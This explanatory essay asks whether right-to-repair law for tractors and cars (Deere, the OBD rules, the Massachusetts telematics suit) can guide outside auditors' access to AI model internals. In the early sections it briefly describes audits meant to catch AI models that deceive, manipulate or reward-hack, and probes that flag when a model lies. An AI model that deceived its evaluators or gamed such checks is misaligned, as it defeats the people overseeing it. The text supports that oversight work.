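# Right-to-repair fights as a precedent for independent access to AI model internals

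## What repair laws require and what AI auditors ask for

The right to repair is the principle that a product's owner, or a shop the owner chooses, should be able to fix it without the manufacturer's consent. Manufacturers began putting proprietary software into their products in the 1980s, according to Communications of the ACM's *Fighting for the Right to Repair*, and in 1998 the US Congress made it illegal to bypass the digital locks that protect it. Several states, including California, New York and Texas, now require manufacturers to supply parts, tools and information. Manufacturers object that outside repair endangers safety, cybersecurity and intellectual property. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US agency for competition and consumer protection, examined repair restrictions in a 2021 report to Congress. In *Remarks of Chair Lina M. Khan* (2023), the agency's head said that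 manufacturers too often had only limited evidence for their safety and security claims.

Outside examination of AI systems has a shorter history. An outside auditor is a person or organization, including university researchers, that examines a developer's models or practices without being employed by the developer. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) argues that such auditors should verify leading developers' safety and security claims, and that they need deep access to non-public information to do so, including model internals, governance records and interviews with staff. Developers who grant such access mostly do so under private contracts, whose terms the public rarely sees.

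People compare the fights over repair and access to AI internals because in each, a single firm controls what outsiders need to examine a product that others depend on. Rumman Chowdhury, who heads the AI testing company Humane Intelligence, has proposed a right to repair for AI. The comparison needs to be tested part by part, because anyone who copies the numbers inside an AI model has the model, whereas a tractor's fault codes are of little use for building another tractor.

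### One repair

Deere & Company, the largest maker of agricultural equipment in the United States, builds combine harvesters that can carry more than 20 electronic control units, small computers that each run some function of the machine. Suppose one of them detects a fault during harvest and stores a diagnostic trouble code, which identifies the fault. The farmer calls an independent repairer, a person or shop that fixes the product but isn't the maker's authorized dealer. The FTC's *Amended Complaint* (2025) against Deere describes the obstacles the repairer then faces. Five states sued alongside the FTC, and Deere has since settled, so what follows is the plaintiffs' account.

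The repairer first has to know what the code means and what usually fixes it. Deere keeps a database of established solutions and a helpdesk that passes unsolved problems to its engineers, and dealers can use both. Next, the repairer needs software that can exchange data with the machine. Dealers use a tool called Full-Function Service ADVISOR to read and clear codes, run tests and calibrate the control units. Finally, some repairs need Deere's permission. If the fix is a new control unit, or one of certain sensors and valves, the technician must also install a "payload file", which the dealer's tool downloads from a Deere server. This is known as parts pairing, in which software lets a replacement part work fully only after the maker has approved it. Dealers cannot see or change the source code in a payload file.

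When the plaintiffs filed, Deere did not offer that tool to independent repairers. Since 2017 it had licensed a weaker version, Customer Service ADVISOR, at $3,160 for the first year. Its users get less diagnostic information, cannot reprogram control units and have no access to the database or the helpdesk. Bosch, Cojali and Texa sell their own tools, but these cannot read and clear every Deere code. The plaintiffs cite 2,958 codes across 14 equipment families that only a dealer could resolve. Only 185 of those came with a message telling the owner to contact a dealer, so an independent repairer may start a job before finding out that a dealer has to finish it. In 2024, dealers generally charged $130 to $200 an hour.

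Breaking a digital lock is legally risky. Section 1201 of US copyright law, added by the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998, forbids it except under exemptions that the government reviews every three years.

### One audit

In November 2026 Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, announced a six-week pilot inside the offices of OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, to begin in early December. The pilot covers OpenAI's own alignment evaluations, the tests it uses to check whether a model behaves as intended. Transluce wants to find out how well those tests catch deception, manipulation and reward hacking, in which a model earns a good score in a way its trainers did not want. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the terms.

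An auditor with that question needs the model itself, to run new tests on it, and the records of earlier tests. Transluce gets a handful of models, at least one of which OpenAI uses only internally, and a large number of transcripts from past training and evaluation runs. It can also read the models' raw chains of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out before its answer. That reasoning may not match what the model actually computed, and to check this an auditor would want tools for reading the model's internals. Transluce may use some of its own tooling on the models, but the published terms do not mention access to the internal numbers that the deepest tools for reading internals need.

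OpenAI decides on every request for further access, and Transluce can send only people OpenAI approves. OpenAI can request redactions of intellectual property and other non-public information, and Transluce may not publish results about internal-only models. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI, though OpenAI covers the computing costs and supplies the devices. Transluce keeps editorial control, will report which requests OpenAI declined, and will give its complete findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

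A full embedded evaluator is an outside auditor who works in the developer's offices with access close to an employee's. Transluce says the pilot does not provide that level of access. But the leading companies had committed in September 2026 to employee-like access to their training, evaluation and deployment, according to Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "employee level" access, which NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) contrasts with the pilot's narrower terms. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names three other assessors: the evaluation groups METR and Apollo Research, and Goodfire, a startup that builds tools for working out why models behave as they do. Apollo Research is sending six people for four months under "scoped rules of access",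 according to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026).

### Inside a model, and four kinds of access

Suppose a bank scores loan applications with a tiny model that takes in two numbers, income and debt, in tens of thousands of dollars. The model multiplies income by 0.8 and debt by −1.2, then adds the results. Those multipliers are its weights, the numbers it learned in training, which determine how it behaves. They stay the same for every applicant. For someone with an income of 5 and a debt of 2, the model computes 4.0 and −2.4, which add up to a score of 1.6. These intermediate numbers are activations, and they change with every input. A large language model also has weights and activations, but it has billions of weights. Anyone who copies them can run the model, even though nobody can tell what a single weight does by looking at it.

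Logs are stored records of what people asked a model, what it wrote, including its reasoning, and what it did. An entry at the bank might hold the date, the application, the reply "decline" and the reason the model gave. Interpretability tools are software that turns weights and activations into statements a person can understand. One example is a probe, a small second network that takes in activations and estimates whether the model's reply is a lie. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) tried this with four open language models.

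*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) adapted the names for the kinds of access from software testing and added two of its own. Under black-box access, the auditor chooses the inputs and sees the outputs. If the bank moved to a language model, the auditor could submit two applications that differ only in the applicant's neighborhood and compare the replies. That may be enough for a question about unlawful discrimination, according to *AI System Access For Researchers and Other Third Parties* (2024), a report from NTIA, the US agency that advises the president on telecommunications. Other questions, such as how much damage a malicious user could do with the model, may require much more access.

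Grey-box access adds some internal signals, commonly the probability the model gave to each possible word. Two applicants might both receive the reply "approve", even though the model gave that word a probability of 97 percent in one case and 51 percent in the other.

White-box access lets an auditor examine all of a model's weights, activations and gradients (which measure how much the output would change if a number inside the model changed slightly) and train the model further. The bank's auditor could look for activations that track the neighborhood, alter them and see whether the decision changes. Casper and colleagues coined the term "de facto white-box" access for an arrangement in which the auditor can run any analysis on the model but cannot copy the weights.

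Outside-the-box access, the paper's other new term, covers the material around the model, such as training data, source code, logs and internal documents. The auditor might learn from this material that the training examples came from branches that had turned away people from one neighborhood for years. This access is separate from white-box access rather than a level above it, because an auditor can have all the documents without having any access to the model.

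Papers define these levels of access differently. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) includes source code and the training procedure in white-box access. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) keeps the black-, grey- and white-box levels but treats information about the model and the time allowed as two further dimensions. It also classes access to chains of thought as black-box. By these definitions, Transluce has described black-box access with a fair amount of information about the model.

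Outside researchers often have to rely on black-box access, while a developer's own teams may see everything, according to *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026). The exceptions are models such as Llama 4 and Qwen, whose developers have published the weights.

### The working parts of an access rule

Repair disputes involve the maker, its authorized dealers, the owners, the independent repairers and the firms that build rival diagnostic tools. AI audits involve the developer, its employees, the outside auditors, and the governments, customers and members of the public who would rely on the auditors' findings. The two sets of parties correspond only loosely. A farmer owns the combine and chooses who repairs it, but nobody outside the developer owns a proprietary model, and the auditor acts for people who mostly have no contract with the developer or the auditor.

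Any rule that forces a firm to open its product has to settle six matters: what the firm must open, who gets access, whose access is the benchmark, what the firm may charge, what is exempt, and who enforces the rule. The table compares the terms sought by the FTC and the states in their suit against Deere with those sought by the more than 100 signatories of AI Evaluator Forum's open letter to AI developers, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026).

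| Working part | What the plaintiffs asked of Deere | What the signatories ask of AI developers |
|---|---|---|
| What the firm must open | All repair resources that dealers have, including the full software tool | Relevant systems, data, tools and physical spaces, and direct talks with staff |
| To whom | Equipment owners and independent repairers | Several independent evaluation organizations |
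| Measured against whose access | Authorized dealers | Highly privileged employees who do comparable risk assessments |
| At what price | Reasonable and nondiscriminatory terms | No price named; no payment that depends on the findings |
| With which exemptions | None listed | Sensitive data of customers and other third parties; time-limited redactions before publication |
| Who enforces it | A federal court | No one named; the signatories want such conditions codified and enforced |

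The third row contains the core of what repair lawyers would call an equal-access rule, a duty to give outsiders the same information and tools that a named insider group already has. Drafters of such a rule don't have to list every tool, and the rule still applies when the maker issues a new one. But access is harder to match when the insiders are employees rather than dealers. A Deere dealer runs a separate business and receives a finished product, which Deere can license to someone else with little change. AI developers have no dealers, so their best-informed insiders are employees, and some of what employees can reach, such as customers' conversations, no outsider should see without restriction.

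What a firm must open also depends on where the data is stored. A trouble code is stored in the machine, so a shop with the right cable and software can read it. Many newer vehicles also send data wirelessly to their maker's servers, a practice known as telematics, so the maker may hold records that the vehicle's owner does not. For proprietary AI models, the developer or its computing suppliers hold the weights and logs from the start.

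Exemptions can make a rule ineffective. Developers seek them mainly to protect trade secrets and privacy. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI have sought significant control over what outside evaluators publish. The letter's signatories accept redaction on such grounds, but only for a limited time. Developers may also sue auditors who work without their consent, or close those auditors' accounts. Some proposals therefore call for a safe harbor, a promise or law that protects good-faith researchers from both.

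The two examples differ most in enforcement. Deere's 10-year settlement requires it to give farmers and independent technicians the same repair tools and software as its dealers, on "fair and reasonable" terms, according to AgWeb's *FTC Orders John Deere Provide Repair Software and Diagnostic Tools to Farmers*. The FTC and the states can go back to court if Deere doesn't comply. If OpenAI refuses a request from Transluce, the agreed appeal goes first to OpenAI's executives and then to the safety committee of its foundation's board.

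## Car diagnostic codes and the rule of equal access with dealers

American carmakers first had to share repair information with independent mechanics because of air pollution. Emission controls wear out, and a car with a failed one can pollute for years while driving normally. Congress therefore required cars to detect such failures and report them in a form any mechanic could read. It also required carmakers to give independent mechanics any emissions-related repair information they gave their dealers.

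### How a car reports a fault

When fuel burns in an engine's cylinder, it pushes a piston that turns the crankshaft. If the fuel fails to burn, the cylinder misfires and the crankshaft briefly slows. A sensor tracks the crankshaft's speed, and the engine's computer can use the timing of the slowdown to work out which cylinder misfired. Misfires increase emissions because unburned fuel goes into the exhaust. If they pass a set threshold, usually on two separate trips, the computer stores a diagnostic trouble code and turns on the "check engine" light. Engineers call this system on-board diagnostics, or OBD.

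To read the code, a mechanic plugs a scan tool (a handheld reader, or a laptop with an adapter) into a 16-pin port under the dashboard. The tool sends a standard request, and the car's computer returns two bytes, 03 and 01, which the tool displays as P0301, the code for a misfire in cylinder 1. The P stands for powertrain (the engine and transmission). The 0 marks a generic code, which the engineering society SAE has defined for all makes. The 3 covers ignition faults and misfires, and the 01 identifies the cylinder.

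Codes that begin with P1 are manufacturer-specific. Carmakers define them for parts and tests that the generic list doesn't cover. On many Hondas, P1259 indicates a fault in the system that varies how the valves open, but another carmaker can use the same number for something unrelated. A cheap scan tool may display the code without its meaning, which the mechanic then has to find elsewhere.

Even with a code as specific as P0301, a mechanic still has to work out which part to replace. The cause could be a spark plug, an ignition coil, a fuel injector or a worn cylinder. The Equipment and Tool Institute, a trade group, complained to regulators in 2001 that many carmakers' instructions told mechanics to swap in a part known to be good. Only a dealer sold the part, and the dealer might not take it back if it was electrical. A better method is to watch live sensor readings and send the car commands,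 for instance to switch off one injector at a time and see whether the engine slows. The trade calls this bi-directional control, and it requires more information from the carmaker than a list of codes.

Language models have no equivalent of P0301, the standard car code for a misfire in cylinder 1. An activation at a given position in one model has no agreed meaning in another, and even the developer may not know what it represents. An auditor with full access to the activations therefore still has to work out what they mean, while a mechanic with a scan tool can look up the code.

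### Emissions law and the equal-access test

The Clean Air Act Amendments of 1990 made on-board diagnostics compulsory and required the port to be the same on all vehicles. Reading the port could not require an access code or a device that only the carmaker supplied, and the data had to be usable without special decoding information. New passenger cars have had to carry such systems since the mid-1990s, according to the US Environmental Protection Agency's *Control of Air Pollution From New Motor Vehicles* (2009), a rule that extended the requirement to heavy trucks.

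A separate paragraph of the same law covers repair information. EPA put it into effect in 1995 and tightened the requirements in *Control of Air Pollution From Motor Vehicles and New Motor Vehicle Engines* (2003). Carmakers must give anyone who repairs vehicles "any and all information needed to make use of" the diagnostic system, along with instructions for emissions-related repairs. They may withhold trade secrets, but not information they already provide, directly or indirectly, to their franchised dealers. Under this equal-access test, the regulator only has to establish whether dealers have a document, which avoids an argument about how secret it really is.

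The agency justified the duty partly by its effect on pollution. In its earlier rule, in the Federal Register (1995), the agency argued that diagnostic systems would cut emissions only if technicians knew how to repair the problems the systems found. By 2003 it could cite industry estimates that independents did up to 80 percent of all service and repairs. Independents also did more of the work on older cars, which tend to pollute more. Carmakers had told the agency that their dealers didn't have enough service bays for all the cars on the road. The agency's other reason was competition. It said a key purpose of the law was to stop carmakers from giving their dealers a large advantage over independents, and it wanted drivers to still be able to choose where to have their cars serviced.

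Consumer law offered much less. Under the Magnuson-Moss Warranty Act, a carmaker generally cannot require owners to use branded parts or authorized service to keep their warranty unless it provides them free. But the act gives nobody access to the data or software needed for the repair, as Glecker (2026) points out in *Will EV owners have the right to repair?*

The 1995 rule let carmakers either sell their own diagnostic tool to independents or give toolmakers the information to build equivalents. The 2003 rule required both. Carmakers also had to put the full text of their repair information on a website within six months of a model's introduction, and then post updates there as soon as dealers got them. From the 2004 model year, cars had to accept new software through a common interface, SAE J2534, so a shop could use one device on several makes. This mattered as much as the duty to disclose,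 because a shop that has to buy a different cable and reader for every brand may be unable to afford to use data it has a legal right to.

Carmakers objected that they already gave independents everything dealers got, and that EPA had no authority to dictate the content of their manuals. EPA replied that dealer access was only the minimum the law required. It had found gaps in the manuals, and technicians at both dealerships and independent shops had reported trouble finding the information they needed. So it ordered carmakers to describe what each monitor (the routine that checks a given emission control) measures, the conditions under which it runs and the threshold at which it reports a failure. Carmakers had to write these descriptions even if dealers had never had them.

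That decision corrected a weakness in the equal-access standard, which gives outsiders only what insiders already have. An AI developer could comply fully with an equal-access rule and still have nothing to show an auditor about a risk its own staff had never tested for.

The main security objection was theft. After a mechanic replaces the engine computer, some cars will not start until someone resets the anti-theft system. Honda said it could control how its licensed dealers handled the reset information but would have no recourse against anyone else who broke a security agreement. The Highway Loss Data Institute, which studies insurance losses, expected the information to reach thieves. The agency answered that a car is not fully repaired if it cannot leave the shop, and that the carmakers had not shown independent repair shops to be inherently less secure than dealers. It let the carmakers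 keep the information off their websites and release it by secure means, but not through dealerships.

The exceptions were narrow. Until the 2007 model year, a carmaker could ask to use another method if it showed that releasing the information would significantly increase the risk of theft. It had to provide that alternative to the technician within 24 hours, at minimal cost. From 2008, carmakers had to design their cars so that a reset needed no special tools. The agency thus accepted that secrecy had some value, but it required carmakers to justify the secrecy and set a deadline for designing cars that didn't need it.

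The agency was less firm about prices. It had proposed capping the price of website access at $20 for a day, $300 for a month and $2,500 for a year. The Automotive Service Association, which represents repair shops, wanted caps of $1, $30 and $365. Carmakers said the agency had no power to set prices. The final rule dropped the caps and required each carmaker to justify its charges, based partly on what its dealers paid, and to report increases of 20 percent or more above inflation. Prices varied widely at the time. One mechanic told the agency that Volvo charged about $1,700 per model per year, while Hyundai charged nothing.

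The biggest omission was repairs unrelated to emissions, which the statute, a clean-air law, could not cover. The agency let carmakers remove functions for those repairs from the tools they sold to independent shops, provided they lowered the price to match. A shop could therefore have the tools to fix a misfire but not the airbags.

### Massachusetts and the national agreement

In November 2012, about 86 percent of those who voted on the question in Massachusetts approved a right-to-repair law for cars. The law covered diagnosis and repair in general, and it required carmakers to sell owners and independent shops the same information and tools that dealers had, on terms that did not unfairly favor dealers. From the 2015 model year, carmakers also had to make the information available through a non-proprietary interface.

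The state legislature had already passed a compromise that summer, too late to take the question off the ballot, so Massachusetts ended up with two conflicting laws. A November 2013 statute merged them. It kept the rule of equal access with dealers, gave carmakers until the 2018 model year to provide the common interface, and treated violations as unfair business practices under state law. Carmakers could route requests for anti-theft information through a system that vets the people asking.

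The statute also left out most telematics. Carmakers had to share wirelessly transmitted repair data only if dealers received it, the repair required it, and independents could not get it any other way. This exclusion did independents little harm when few repairs depended on such data. In 2020, Massachusetts voters approved another law, this time on telematics, and carmakers challenged it in court.

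The 2013 statute bound carmakers in only one state. In January 2014, two carmakers' associations and two repair and parts trade groups signed an agreement to apply its main terms in all 50 states. In return, the repair groups stopped campaigning for similar laws elsewhere. Independent repairers across the country gained equal access years before they could have won it state by state, but that access rested on a voluntary agreement instead of a law. Disputes went to a panel that the parties set up, and the terms did not apply to carmakers that stayed out, such as Tesla. The agreement also kept the statute's exclusion of telematics.

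A newer industry pledge, the Automotive Repair Data Sharing Commitment of 2023, says that carmakers should not use telematics to get around their duty to share repair data. It is voluntary too, and Glecker does not consider it a replacement for enforceable rules. The federal government does little in this area, according to GAO, Congress's investigative agency. GAO's 2024 report found that the federal road-safety regulator gets involved in right-to-repair matters only when they affect safety.

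### What mechanics report in 2026

The drafters of the equal access rule intended independent shops to be able to do nearly any job a dealer can. *Closing Shop*, a report published in November 2026, argues that they are far from that (Wiens, Proctor and O'Reilly, 2026). Wiens, Proctor and O'Reilly work for iFixit, US PIRG Education Fund and FULU, all of which campaign for repair rights. They surveyed independent shops across the country, compared manufacturers' software prices, read the contracts that mechanics must accept and mapped one brand's dealers.

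Eighty-eight percent of the mechanics surveyed had turned away at least one repair in the past year because they could not get or afford the software it needed. The median estimate of time spent buying access, downloading, logging in and waiting was 1.25 hours for repairs that require the manufacturer's software.

The report's executive summary doesn't state how many mechanics responded or how they were recruited, which makes it hard to know how far the 88 percent can be generalized. Shops with software trouble are more likely to fill in a survey about it. Ferraina (2026), who owns a shop in Cambridge, Massachusetts, described a visit from a right-to-repair campaigner with a survey hosted by PIRG in *Right to Repair Survey*, a March 2026 post on a technicians' forum. Ferraina then shared the link with other mechanics. This may not have been the same survey, but if it was, the respondents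 were not a random sample. Ferraina reported few problems overall but now works on hardly any German cars because reprogramming them takes so long.

The report's best-known figure, $12 billion a year, comes from a model. TechSpot's *Tech-packed cars are driving up repair bills and insurance costs* (2026) sets out the inputs. About one in five repairs at independent shops needs the manufacturer's software. At 1.25 hours each, the national total is 83 million hours a year, which implies roughly 66 million such repairs. The authors value an hour at $140, a typical shop rate:

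83 million hours × $140 per hour ≈ $11.6 billion

Subscription fees would add to this total. But $140 is what a shop charges its customers, not what it pays a mechanic, and a mechanic can work on another car during a download. Dealers' technicians also have to log in and wait, so only the part of the 1.25 hours that a dealer would not have lost bears on equal access. The $12 billion estimate doesn't separate that part from the rest.

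The result also depends heavily on the one-in-five estimate. In the Auto Care Association's *Repair shop trends amidst a challenging consumer environment* (2026), independent shops said that roughly half of incoming vehicles need programming. That survey counted vehicles needing programming, while the one-in-five estimate counts repairs involving manufacturer software, so the two figures can both be right. Still, substituting a half for a fifth would raise the total to about $29 billion, so the $12 billion figure is best read as a rough indication that the cost is large.

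Other surveys also find that independents have trouble, though most come from interested parties. The Auto Care Association, which signed the 2014 agreement under an earlier name, now backs a federal repair law. In its *84% of Independent Repair Shops View Vehicle Data Access as Top Issue* (2024), 63 percent of shops reported difficulty with routine repairs every day or every week. BNN Bloomberg's *Auto repair shops face big hurdles as cars get more technologically advanced* (2026) describes a study in which about a third of independent shops could not calibrate certain safety systems or found it uneconomic. One respondent paid $150 to $200 a month for subscriptions, while others paid $2,000 to $4,000.

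Even if every carmaker charges independents exactly what it charges dealers for diagnostic software, independents pay far more per repair. A Nissan dealer needs one brand's software and uses it all day, while an independent may see five makes in a morning and need a subscription for each. Wiens and colleagues therefore ask for more than equal pricing: they want basic diagnostic software to be free and other software capped at $100 a month or $1,000 a year per car. The EPA abandoned a similar but higher cap in 2003.

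Security checks can also stop a repair after the owner has paid. TechSpot describes a case from the report in which a Ford Ranger Raptor owner replaced a faulty anti-lock brake module, then bought Ford's diagnostic software and an adapter. The software required professional security credentials to reset the anti-theft system. The new part was already installed, and the owner said the truck either wouldn't start or stalled when put into gear.

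Carmakers had answered the general charge before *Closing Shop* appeared. *Small businesses need the Right to Repair*, a Washington Examiner article in favor of repair laws, acknowledges that carmakers say they already share the "necessary" diagnostic information with independents. In February 2025 their main association, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, wrote to members of Congress to criticize earlier federal bills and propose its own, the SAFE Repair Act. The Automotive Service Association, which had once asked the EPA for access at $1 a day, joined in the letter. The act would build on existing protocols and preserve parity between dealers and independents, according to *2026 Shaping Up to Be Big Year* (Bigelow, 2025).

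The carmakers may well be right that independent shops have the same access as dealers. Most of the mechanics' complaints in *Closing Shop* concern cost and delay, and a carmaker can impose both while offering independents everything its dealers have. Glecker also reports that carmakers and most of the independent repair groups GAO interviewed agreed that the port under the dashboard still supplies the data a mechanic needs for most repairs.

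## Car data on the maker's servers and the security objection

Telematics lets a carmaker read a car's trouble codes while the owner is driving, whereas a mechanic with a scan tool can read them only when the car is in the shop. According to Wiens and colleagues, most new cars send fault codes, oil life and location over the cellular network to their maker's servers, and some also report how hard the driver brakes and accelerates. General Motors uses this data to email owners a monthly diagnostic report. If an owner opts in, the company also sends some alerts to a dealer, who can contact the owner to schedule the work.

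Independent repairers don't get these alerts. Chad Bechtel of Precision Tune Auto Care, a repair chain, told Wiens and colleagues that with the alerts, the shop would order parts when a customer's check-engine light came on and then call the customer. Truck fleets already work this way. Glenn Wilder, who owns a repair shop in North Scituate, Massachusetts, said dealers have an advantage because they get the customer in for the diagnosis, and most people won't then tell the dealer they want a second opinion.

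Owners can also be unaware of the data collected about their driving. In January 2024 the New York Times reporter Kashmir Hill checked the app for her family's Chevrolet Bolt. It listed the family as not enrolled in GM's driving-monitoring program and gave her no driving records. Her husband later requested his file from the data broker LexisNexis and found details of 203 trips.

Mechanics can usually still read a trouble code from the car's port, so telematics mostly gives dealers the code sooner. The Massachusetts Legislature's 2013 statute, *An Act Relative to Automotive Repair*, did nothing about that advantage. Its exclusion of telematics covered any code that a mechanic could read from the port, even if the dealer had received it days earlier.

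### What Massachusetts voters approved in 2020

In November 2020, about three-quarters of Massachusetts voters approved a ballot measure to change this, the Data Access Law. Carmakers had spent $25 million opposing it, according to the Office of Senator Warren (2023). *An Act to Enhance, Update and Protect...* (Massachusetts Legislature), the text of the law, covers "mechanical data", meaning any data from a particular vehicle that relates to diagnosing, repairing or maintaining it. The law has two requirements.

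The first concerns the diagnostic system in every car. Access to it must be standardized, and a carmaker may not require its own authorization, "directly or indirectly". The only exception is an authorization system that is the same for all makes and models sold in the state and is run by a body unaffiliated with any manufacturer.

The second demand applies only to makers that use telematics. From the 2022 model year, they must equip their vehicles with an "inter-operable, standardized and open access platform" that can transmit all mechanical data securely. If a brake sensor fails, the owner can open an app, look at the data and authorize a shop to see it until the repair is done. The shop gets the data directly from the platform and can send commands to parts inside the car if the repair requires it, and neither the owner nor the shop has to ask a dealer.

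If a carmaker denies access, the owner or repair shop can sue for three times their losses or $10,000 per denial, whichever is greater.

Read literally, this goes further than an equal-access rule. It covers all mechanical data, whether or not dealers receive it, so a carmaker could not avoid the duty by withholding data from its dealers too. But the law relied on the platform and the independent body, and neither existed. Carmakers could not set up the body themselves, because it would then be affiliated with them. Their trade group, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2023), told the court that the drafters had made immediate compliance impossible to gain a "bargaining chip" in negotiations. Whatever the drafters intended, the state's own expert agreed at trial that carmakers had no immediate way to comply with the first demand.

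### The carmakers' case

The Alliance sued 17 days after the vote. At the court's request, the state's attorney general agreed not to enforce the law until the judge ruled.

The carmakers worried more about mechanics sending commands than about mechanics reading data. Many repairs require commands, such as one to release an electronic parking brake, but a command sent to a moving car can be dangerous. Stellantis, which owns Jeep and Dodge, therefore fits some cars with a secure gateway, which blocks most commands from a diagnostic tool until the carmaker's system approves the tool. The Alliance argued that the new law would force carmakers to remove such protections, because it barred them from authorizing access themselves and nobody else was available to do it. If a court later struck down the law, carmakers could not restore the protections in cars they had already sold.

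The state replied that the law left room for security checks because it prohibited carmakers only from controlling authorization, which determines what a user may do, and not authentication, which establishes who the user is. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation's *Plaintiff's Brief Regarding Textual Interpretation of the Data Access Law* (2022) called this unworkable. The brief compared authorization to deciding which doors a key will open, and authentication to identifying the person who gets the key. A carmaker that could check identities but not limit what each person did would gain little protection.

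The Alliance also objected to the law's exception. It said in its brief that a single body with the keys to every make would be "a single point of attack for all vehicles in Massachusetts", whereas a hacker now has to break into cars one at a time.

That description fits an attack through the port but not one through telematics, because a carmaker's servers already connect to large numbers of its cars. Secure Repairs' *Statement on Ruling Upholding Massachusetts Auto Right to Repair Law* gives the example of Subaru's STARLINK service. The researcher Sam Curry found a flaw there, since fixed, that exposed location and driver data for millions of cars to anyone with a license plate number. In 2015 Fiat Chrysler recalled about 1.4 million vehicles after two researchers took control of a Jeep over its cellular connection. Both weaknesses were in systems that the carmakers controlled, so keeping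 independent repairers out had not made those systems safe. The Jeep case does support the carmakers' point that a remote attacker can reach a car's controls. Letting more people send remote commands would also create more passwords and devices for an attacker to steal.

To get a state law struck down on these grounds, the carmakers had to show that federal law overrode it, a doctrine called preemption. Federal law overrides a state law if a company cannot obey both, or if the state law obstructs what Congress was trying to achieve. The federal Vehicle Safety Act forbids carmakers to disable equipment they installed to meet a federal safety standard, and the Clean Air Act has a similar ban for emission controls. The Alliance argued that the software protections around brakes, steering, airbags and engine computers counted as part of that equipment.

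The Massachusetts Attorney General's *Defendant's Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiff's Emergency Motion for Temporary Restraining Order* (2023) answered that no federal safety standard covers cybersecurity, as the road-safety regulator had acknowledged. A carmaker that adds software protection is therefore going beyond the standards, so a state law affecting that protection doesn't conflict with them. The argument from the Clean Air Act was even weaker, since that act was the first to require carmakers to share repair information with independent repairers.

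At the trial in 2021, the judge questioned the expert witnesses together. Craig Smith, an expert for the state, said that "mechanical data" meant only the data dealers use for diagnosis, maintenance and repair. Bryson Bort, one of the Alliance's experts, replied that this was a different scope and said "I wouldn't have an issue with that". Another, Daniel Garrie, said a more pragmatic reading made the law seem "a lot more feasible". The state's brief treats these answers as an admission that carmakers could comply safely. The answers undercut the claim that safe compliance is impossible, but the experts were agreeing to a narrower law than the one voters had read. Under Smith's interpretation, the measure becomes an equal-access rule again, and the words "open access" add little to it.

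The attorney general also accused carmakers of not trying to comply. Shortly after the vote, some GM engineers began planning a minimal technical solution. Kevin Tierney, a GM manager who had already concluded that the company could not comply, arranged for one of the engineers to meet GM's lawyers, and the planning stopped, according to the state's brief. By October 2022, neither GM nor Stellantis had tried to develop a way to comply.

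### The safety agency changes its position

The judge had still not ruled almost two years after the trial, so the attorney general announced that enforcement would begin on June 1, 2023. The court rejected the carmakers' last-minute request to block it.

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator, then told 22 carmakers in a letter dated June 13 that the Vehicle Safety Act preempted the Massachusetts law (NHTSA, 2023). The agency objected to combining open remote access with the ability to send commands, because an attacker "here or abroad" could use the two together to interfere with steering, acceleration or braking in many vehicles at once. It said it expected the carmakers to comply fully with their federal obligations.

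Supporters of the law were angry about the timing. The Massachusetts Right to Repair Committee (2023) pointed out that the judge had invited NHTSA to take part in the case from the outset and the agency had declined. At the start of the trial, the Justice Department had told the court that it took no position on preemption. A footnote in the letter also stated incorrectly that the 2014 national agreement already gave independent repairers secure access to telematics, when that agreement left most telematics out.

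The letter also warned carmakers against switching telematics off. The law applies only to makers that use a telematics system, so the state had argued that they could comply at once by disabling it. Subaru and Kia did this for vehicles in Massachusetts, so a law meant to give drivers control of their telematics data left some of them without telematics. The Alliance conceded that Subaru's cars without telematics were safe and met federal standards when sold, which helped the state's case in court. But telematics can alert emergency services after a crash, and some makers use it to fix safety defects remotely.

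On August 22, 2023, NHTSA withdrew most of its objection. In a letter to the state, it now said the danger was that someone could send commands remotely and "at scale". Carmakers could avoid this by offering a short-range wireless connection, such as Bluetooth, that gave an owner or an authorized shop all the mechanical data for that one car. An attacker would have to be near the car and could not use the connection to attack thousands of cars on the road. NHTSA (2023) said federal law would not preempt this arrangement if carmakers implemented it carefully, though they might need a reasonable time to develop it.

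The agency added that its concerns did not rest on a belief that independent repairers posed a greater cybersecurity risk than carmakers or dealers. That is hard to reconcile with the compromise. A December 2023 letter from the Office of Representative Auchincloss (2023) complained that NHTSA let carmakers keep their remote access while proposing more limited access for independents. A Bluetooth connection is useful once the car is in the shop, where a mechanic can often get the same data with a cable. It would not let Bechtel's shop call a customer whose warning light had just come on. The compromise dealt with the security risk mainly by giving up the access before a shop visit that made telematics data valuable to independents.

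In its own August letter, the state said carmakers could use any wireless technology that provided the required access, including cellular and Wi-Fi, not just short-range connections, according to Seyfarth's *Judge Denies Industry Challenge To Massachusetts Data Access Law* (2025). The state had also suggested that carmakers could comply within months by supplying a wireless dongle, a small device that plugs into the port under the dashboard. The dongle would take data from the car and bypass the carmaker's servers.

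### The dismissal and the appeal

A new judge, Denise Casper, took over the case in January 2025 and dismissed it on February 11. Casper found that the Alliance lacked standing to bring the claims on behalf of its members. Carmakers' systems differ, and the state had argued that some members, such as Toyota, had no secure gateway and could already comply with the first demand. The court also held that the Alliance had not proved that the law obstructed what Congress intended, according to MLex's *US automakers fail to get Massachusetts right-to-repair law blocked* (2025). According to Law360's *Alliance for Automotive Innovation v. Andrea Joy Campbell*, the decision rested on a limited reading of the law and the lack of a clear conflict with federal statutes. The decision did not establish that anyone had built a secure version of the platform.

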